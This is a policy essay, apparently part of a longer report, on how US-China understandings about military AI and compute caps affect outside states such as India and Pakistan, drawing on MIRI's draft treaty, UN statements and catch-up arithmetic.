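India does belong to Pax Silica, the grouping the United States launched in December 2025 in response to China's position in the AI supply chain. India was not among the small set of initial partners, which opposition politicians in New Delhi used against the government, but it joined in February 2026. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about prosperity and secure supplies, including the energy and minerals that AI requires. Because Pax Silica is an economic grouping, membership gives India no say in what Washington and Beijing agree about weapons.

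Pax Silica could still affect the chain. India has far fewer AI chips than the United States or China, and better access to them would help its armed forces as well as its companies. The 2005 nuclear agreement was also about civilian trade, and it gave Pakistan another reason to build warheads. Pax Silica could alarm Pakistan's generals in the same way, even though Washington designed it with China in mind.

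China has its own group of AI partners. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

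That objection is aimed mainly at American chip controls and at groupings like Pax Silica. It is somewhat inconsistent with two-way talks between the leading AI powers, which exclude every other country. China answers that these talks benefit everyone. This has some merit, because India and Pakistan would also suffer if software helped start a war between the United States and China. But they have no part in deciding the rules and no standing to complain if either side breaks them.

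If China required a human in all its major military decisions, the rule would protect India as well as the United States. But a commander can configure the same system differently in different places, so China could keep strict human approval for operations near American ships and looser rules on the Himalayan border. The United States would have little reason to check or object.

### Resentment is easier to find than changed plans

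Outsiders seem to feel left out. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's forum that negotiations in which Taiwan has no seat increasingly determine its fate. After the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Both are outside analysts, and neither was talking about military AI. Hung was mainly concerned with American arms sales and guarantees, and Eyal with the attack on international courts.

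There is no comparable evidence that a third state has changed its military AI programme because of the US-China understandings. The Indian army's AI roadmap, the defence ministry's talks about an AI centre and India's plans to buy weapons for another drone war all came before the Beijing summit of May 2026, so they cannot be responses to it or to the promises that followed.

A large response would be surprising this early, because armed forces take years to budget for a new concern and the Shenzhen promise was only weeks old in early December 2026. Outsiders also have little to respond to, because in Richardson's equations they react to how much their rivals build, and the United States and China have not agreed to build more or less.

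If India does react, it may be to warmer relations between the United States and China rather than to any rule about AI. An Indian government that doubted whether Washington would warn it of Chinese moves on the border would have good reason to spend more on its own satellites, sensors and software, and some of these would work just as well against Pakistan.

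## How could an AI agreement between two rivals allow for a third?

Two rivals can safely leave a third state out of some promises but not others. For both behavioural rules and capability limits, this depends on whether keeping the promise leaves a party worse off when an outsider doesn't do the same.

### What a promise costs when an outsider ignores it

A crisis channel requires the United States and China to give up almost nothing. If they warn each other about runaway software and Russia warns nobody, Russia gains no advantage over either of them. The channel is still better than none if a Russian system caused the incident, but it helps less because neither government knows what happened.

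A country whose weapons can survive an attack also gives up little by keeping a human in launch decisions. If Russia let software order a launch, American submarines would be no easier to find, and a president could still take an hour to decide how to retaliate. A country that plans to launch on warning gives up more, because a human decision uses some of the few minutes available.

A rule that covers ordinary combat puts a state at a greater disadvantage against a rival that hasn't agreed to it. If India promised China that a person would approve every drone strike, and Pakistan promised nothing, Indian drones could not finish an attack after Pakistan jammed their radio links, while Pakistani drones could still do so under Indian jamming. India would have to limit the promise to the Chinese border or expect to break it.

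If two rivals cap their training computation (the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model) far above a third state's level, the cap puts them at no disadvantage to that state at first. But the third state keeps using more computation, and eventually it overtakes them.

### How long does a lead last?

If states A and B froze their training computation at eight times the level of an outsider, C, then C would need three doublings to catch up. That would take three years at one doubling a year, or eighteen months at two doublings a year.

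| What happens | Gap left | One doubling a year | Two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| C simply keeps growing | 8 times | 3 years | 18 months |
| C copies a method that halves the computation it needs | 4 times | 2 years | 12 months |
| C also smuggles in as many chips as it already has | 2 times | 1 year | 6 months |
| Chip controls halve C's growth rate, with no copying or smuggling | 8 times | 6 years | 3 years |

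Copied methods count as extra computation because they let C train an equally good model with fewer calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. (The institute thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone.) If C doubled its computing power each year and its methods improved at the estimated rate, its effective computation would grow sixfold a year, and it would catch up in about 14 months.

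A single invention can save even more. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, which would close nearly the whole gap at once. But the threefold trend is for the entire field, and American and Chinese researchers do much of its work. If A and B stopped publishing, C would have less to copy and would probably improve more slowly.

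Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, shortens the wait most. If A had released a model at its frozen level, C could match it the same day by downloading it. C still couldn't train a better model, but it could adapt this one for its army or use it to help with research. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications.

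Controls on chip supply delay C, but perhaps by less than they seem to. Even if an embargo stopped C's computing power from growing, methods that became three times as efficient each year would close an eightfold gap in about 23 months.

Real gaps can be wider. Even if each of India's roughly 38,000 AI processors matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have about a thirtieth of the computing power of the largest American data centre, a gap of nearly five doublings. But China's site at Horinger is nearly four doublings behind the same data centre, so a freeze at existing levels could lock in a large Chinese disadvantage, and no clause about outsiders would make that easier for Beijing to accept.

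The members may also abandon a cap before the outsider draws level. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader keeps pausing while a laggard races only if it thinks losing control of the AI would be bad enough. Suppose that A and B act as a single leader in a winner-take-all race. Using the same values as before, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Leader's chance of winning if neither side cut corners | How bad a catastrophe must be, compared with how good a safe win is |
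|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 times |
| 75% | 3.9 times |
| 50% | 8.9 times |

Suppose the members thought a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good. They would keep the cap while their chance of winning was 75%, but would drop it soon afterwards, when C was still well behind. If A and B disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would be, the less worried of the two would leave first.

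### Setting the limit above the outsider's reach

The simplest design is for the two rivals to set their cap so high that the third state can't come close to it for years. This requires nothing from the third state, and the superpowers' ceilings on nuclear weapons worked the same way.

A freeze between A and B is useful for less time than C needs to catch up, because A and B need time to bring back data centres that have stood idle or turned to other work, and to rebuild research teams that have broken up. If restarting takes a year, A and B have to decide whether to restart within two years of the freeze's start if C doubles once a year, and within six months if C doubles twice a year.

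A high cap also permits more of what the members fear. That may be acceptable if A and B mainly want to save money or slow each other down. It makes little sense if they fear that the next large model could escape human control, because they would then want a cap below the level at which that could happen, no matter how advanced C's AI is.

MIRI's draft takes this second approach. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the limit. A thousand would take about twelve days, and India's 38,000 chips would take about seven hours if they were all as good as H100s and could work together on a single training run.

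The limit is therefore well within the reach of many outsiders, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last "a couple of years" before the next competitor did. These are rough guesses based on rankings of each country's models in 2025, but the second estimate falls within the range of the hypothetical case. MIRI concludes that the halt has to cover every country.

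### Raising the limit or leaving

An escalator clause, like those in the naval treaties of the 1930s, would let A and B raise their cap as C grew. Suppose the cap doubles whenever C reaches half of it. With C doubling once a year, the cap stays at 8 for two years, then rises to 16 and doubles every year after that. The freeze then becomes a race at C's pace, but this may still be much slower than A and B would have gone without the agreement, so the clause could still be useful.

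The trigger would need evidence that other governments would accept. In 1938 the naval powers had trouble proving what Japan was building, and training runs are harder to see than battleships. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000. An escalator could therefore depend on C's visible computing power, though this would miss gains from better methods.

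A more basic objection is that an escalator suits an agreement about military balance much better than one about losing control of AI. More battleships did help a navy against a rival's battleships. But if A responds to C's uncontrollable model by building a larger and less controllable model of its own, it gains no protection from C's model and gives the world a second chance of disaster.

MIRI's draft agreement has no escalator clause. The head of its technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

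The other option is to withdraw. The draft allows a state to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, much as the 1963 test ban does, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. If C's level doubles twice a year, it quadruples during the notice period. A member that wanted to be free of the agreement by the time C caught up would therefore have to give notice while C was still at a quarter of the member's level.

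Even withdrawing would not help much, because the departing state must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still attack its AI projects afterwards. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult, since one departure could restart the race for everyone. But a government worried about an outsider will consider these terms before it signs, and it's hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting them.

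### Waiting for named states to join

Countries can also agree that a treaty will take effect only once particular states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, including India and Pakistan. Neither has signed, and India objected that the drafters had named it without its consent. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and the treaty has not taken effect. Most countries followed it anyway, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after 1996.

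A clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until C joined would fully protect A and B from being capped while C was free. But it would also give C a veto, and A and B would keep racing while C decided. If the clause required every state in a chain of rivals to join, each could wait for the next, as has happened with fissile material.

A deadline might work better. A and B could adopt the cap at once and let it lapse on a fixed date unless C had joined, a little like the 1936 rule on the size of battleship guns. C would lose something by staying out, because its two larger rivals would start growing again. If restarting took a year and C doubled once a year, the deadline could be up to two years away. If C doubled twice a year, it could be at most six months away, which isn't long to negotiate a treaty.

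### Linking one pair to the next

Einhorn and Sidhu asked whether a third country should accept the same limits as the two parties or support them with smaller measures of its own. Their group's 2017 proposals include both approaches.

The group proposed extending India and Pakistan's promises on nuclear facilities and accidents to China and the United States. It also drew on a 2015 understanding between Washington and Beijing on cyber operations. All four states would agree not to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime, and would consider ruling out attacks on nuclear command systems too. A state that suffered a serious cyberattack on its infrastructure would tell the other three.

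Such notices would partly make up for India and Pakistan's absence from the US-China incident channel. But they would come from the victim, and the most useful warning would come from the country whose software had escaped. A modern version could require notices from both. The states could add this requirement one country at a time, since India would gain from a warning whether or not Pakistan also received one.

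None of the four-state measures caps the number of weapons. A separate list for the United States and China comes closest. Under it, Washington would not try to negate China's nuclear deterrent, and China would not seek as many weapons as the United States. The proposals are weaker further along the chain. China and India would consider notifying each other of missile tests, and India and Pakistan would consider restraint "where feasible".

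Governments could go further and make each pair's agreement conditional on the one before it. China might accept a limit towards India only while the United States kept one towards China, and India might do the same for Pakistan. This reflects which rival each state fears, but it is fragile. If each of the three agreements had a 90% chance of surviving any given year, independently of the others, a single agreement would have a 59% chance of lasting five years, and all three would have a 21% chance. If the agreements weren't conditional on each other, the failure of one wouldn't automatically end the rest.

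Supporting the agreement may be more practical for the third state than joining it. If India and Pakistan banned some type of autonomous weapon between themselves, China could keep the weapon but promise not to sell it to Pakistan, which buys most of its imported arms from China. India would still face Chinese weapons in the Himalayas, so it would only agree to ban a weapon that it needed mainly against Pakistan.

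### Joint pressure on outsiders

If the outsider won't join, A and B can try to hold it back. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this approach. Their draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another but require sellers to refuse outsiders. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans.

Such an embargo is plausible because few companies make the important parts. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. China has a growing chip industry, but China would be part of the embargo.

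The agreement could not work without Taiwan, but China would not let Taiwan sign as a state. The draft borrows a solution from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan could make similar arrangements for chips.

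An embargo would also test whether the United States and China trusted each other, because each would suspect the other of enforcing it less strictly against its friends. China would have to cut off Pakistan and Russia, and the United States would have to cut off India if India stayed out of the agreement.

As a last resort, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat these as provocations. Outsiders would not have made that promise, and some, such as Russia, India and Pakistan, could respond with nuclear weapons. The paper's precedents include the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

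The oversight also has a gap. An Executive Council would review whether each attack was necessary and proportionate. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so presumably either could block a finding against itself.

Pressure might work better if combined with an incentive. Membership of MIRI's agreement would bring access to chips, which could be valuable to a small country. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The proposal was meant to support development in the Global South, not arms control, but inspectors could monitor a shared pool more easily than a dozen national ones. A state that used one would also have less reason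 to build its own. However, India and Pakistan would be unlikely to pool their military computing.

### A treaty open to every country

At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. In the UN's own account, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), his request was slightly softer, asking states to "begin discussions".

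Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that humans alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and he repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

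These are mostly behavioural rules and shared testing methods, and an outsider that ignored them would gain little. A year is also shorter than either catch-up time in the simple hypothetical case. But that comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because a framework without a cap would leave A, B and C all free to keep growing.

The deadline looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do the work. The UN already has a forum open to all governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. GDN Online reported that the Dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty.

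An open treaty also doesn't ensure that the states that matter will join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms agreement, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left and built a bomb. India objected to China's privileged status under the treaty, and it could object in the same way to an AI treaty that let the leaders keep their advantage.

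MIRI's draft agreement is open to all countries, but the United States and China would run it. A university in Barbados that wanted to train a model on 20 H100 chips for a week would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and its decisions would bind everyone. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, seems unlikely to sign this, since she said at the November summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

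### Should the two leaders start alone?

The case for starting with the United States and China is mostly practical. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by the "immense concentration" of computing infrastructure and talent. If both countries stopped, most of the largest training runs would stop, and nobody else could replace them quickly.

Two governments can also reach an agreement faster than twenty, and revise it faster when the technology changes. Scher and colleagues keep their council small mainly for this reason. They expect that a coalition led by both powers could attract nearly all other states, some of them reluctantly. That seems reasonable for countries that depend on one of the two for trade or protection, but less so for Russia, or for India, which has refused such offers before.

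Consent is the strongest argument on the other side. At the Geneva meeting, Guterres said that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He was talking about the spread of AI in general, but the complaint would also apply to two governments that set the rules for everyone else. Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026).

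Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's main meeting in 2026, up from three in 2017. Speeches don't commit governments to action, though, and small states can do little to upset a deal between Washington and Beijing. A middle-sized power with its own engineers and a grievance can turn down the treaty and keep building AI.

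How much these objections matter depends on what the two leaders agree to. They can set up a crisis channel or promise to keep humans in launch decisions without consulting India, and leave it no worse off. Waiting for 190 other governments would only delay something useful. A cap is different because outsiders can undo it by expanding their own AI programs, and the members may want to stop them by force.

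MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty roughly follows this order, although Scher and colleagues describe it as one possible path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by declaring, among other things, that neither would be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, using standard forms that other countries could adopt. They would not try out limits and verification between themselves until the third stage, and the full international agreement would follow in the fourth.

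Leaving C out of the first two stages gives it no advantage. C could begin to catch up if A and B bind themselves in the third stage, so they would need to bring C in, or decide what to do about it, before that stage has lasted as long as their lead over C.
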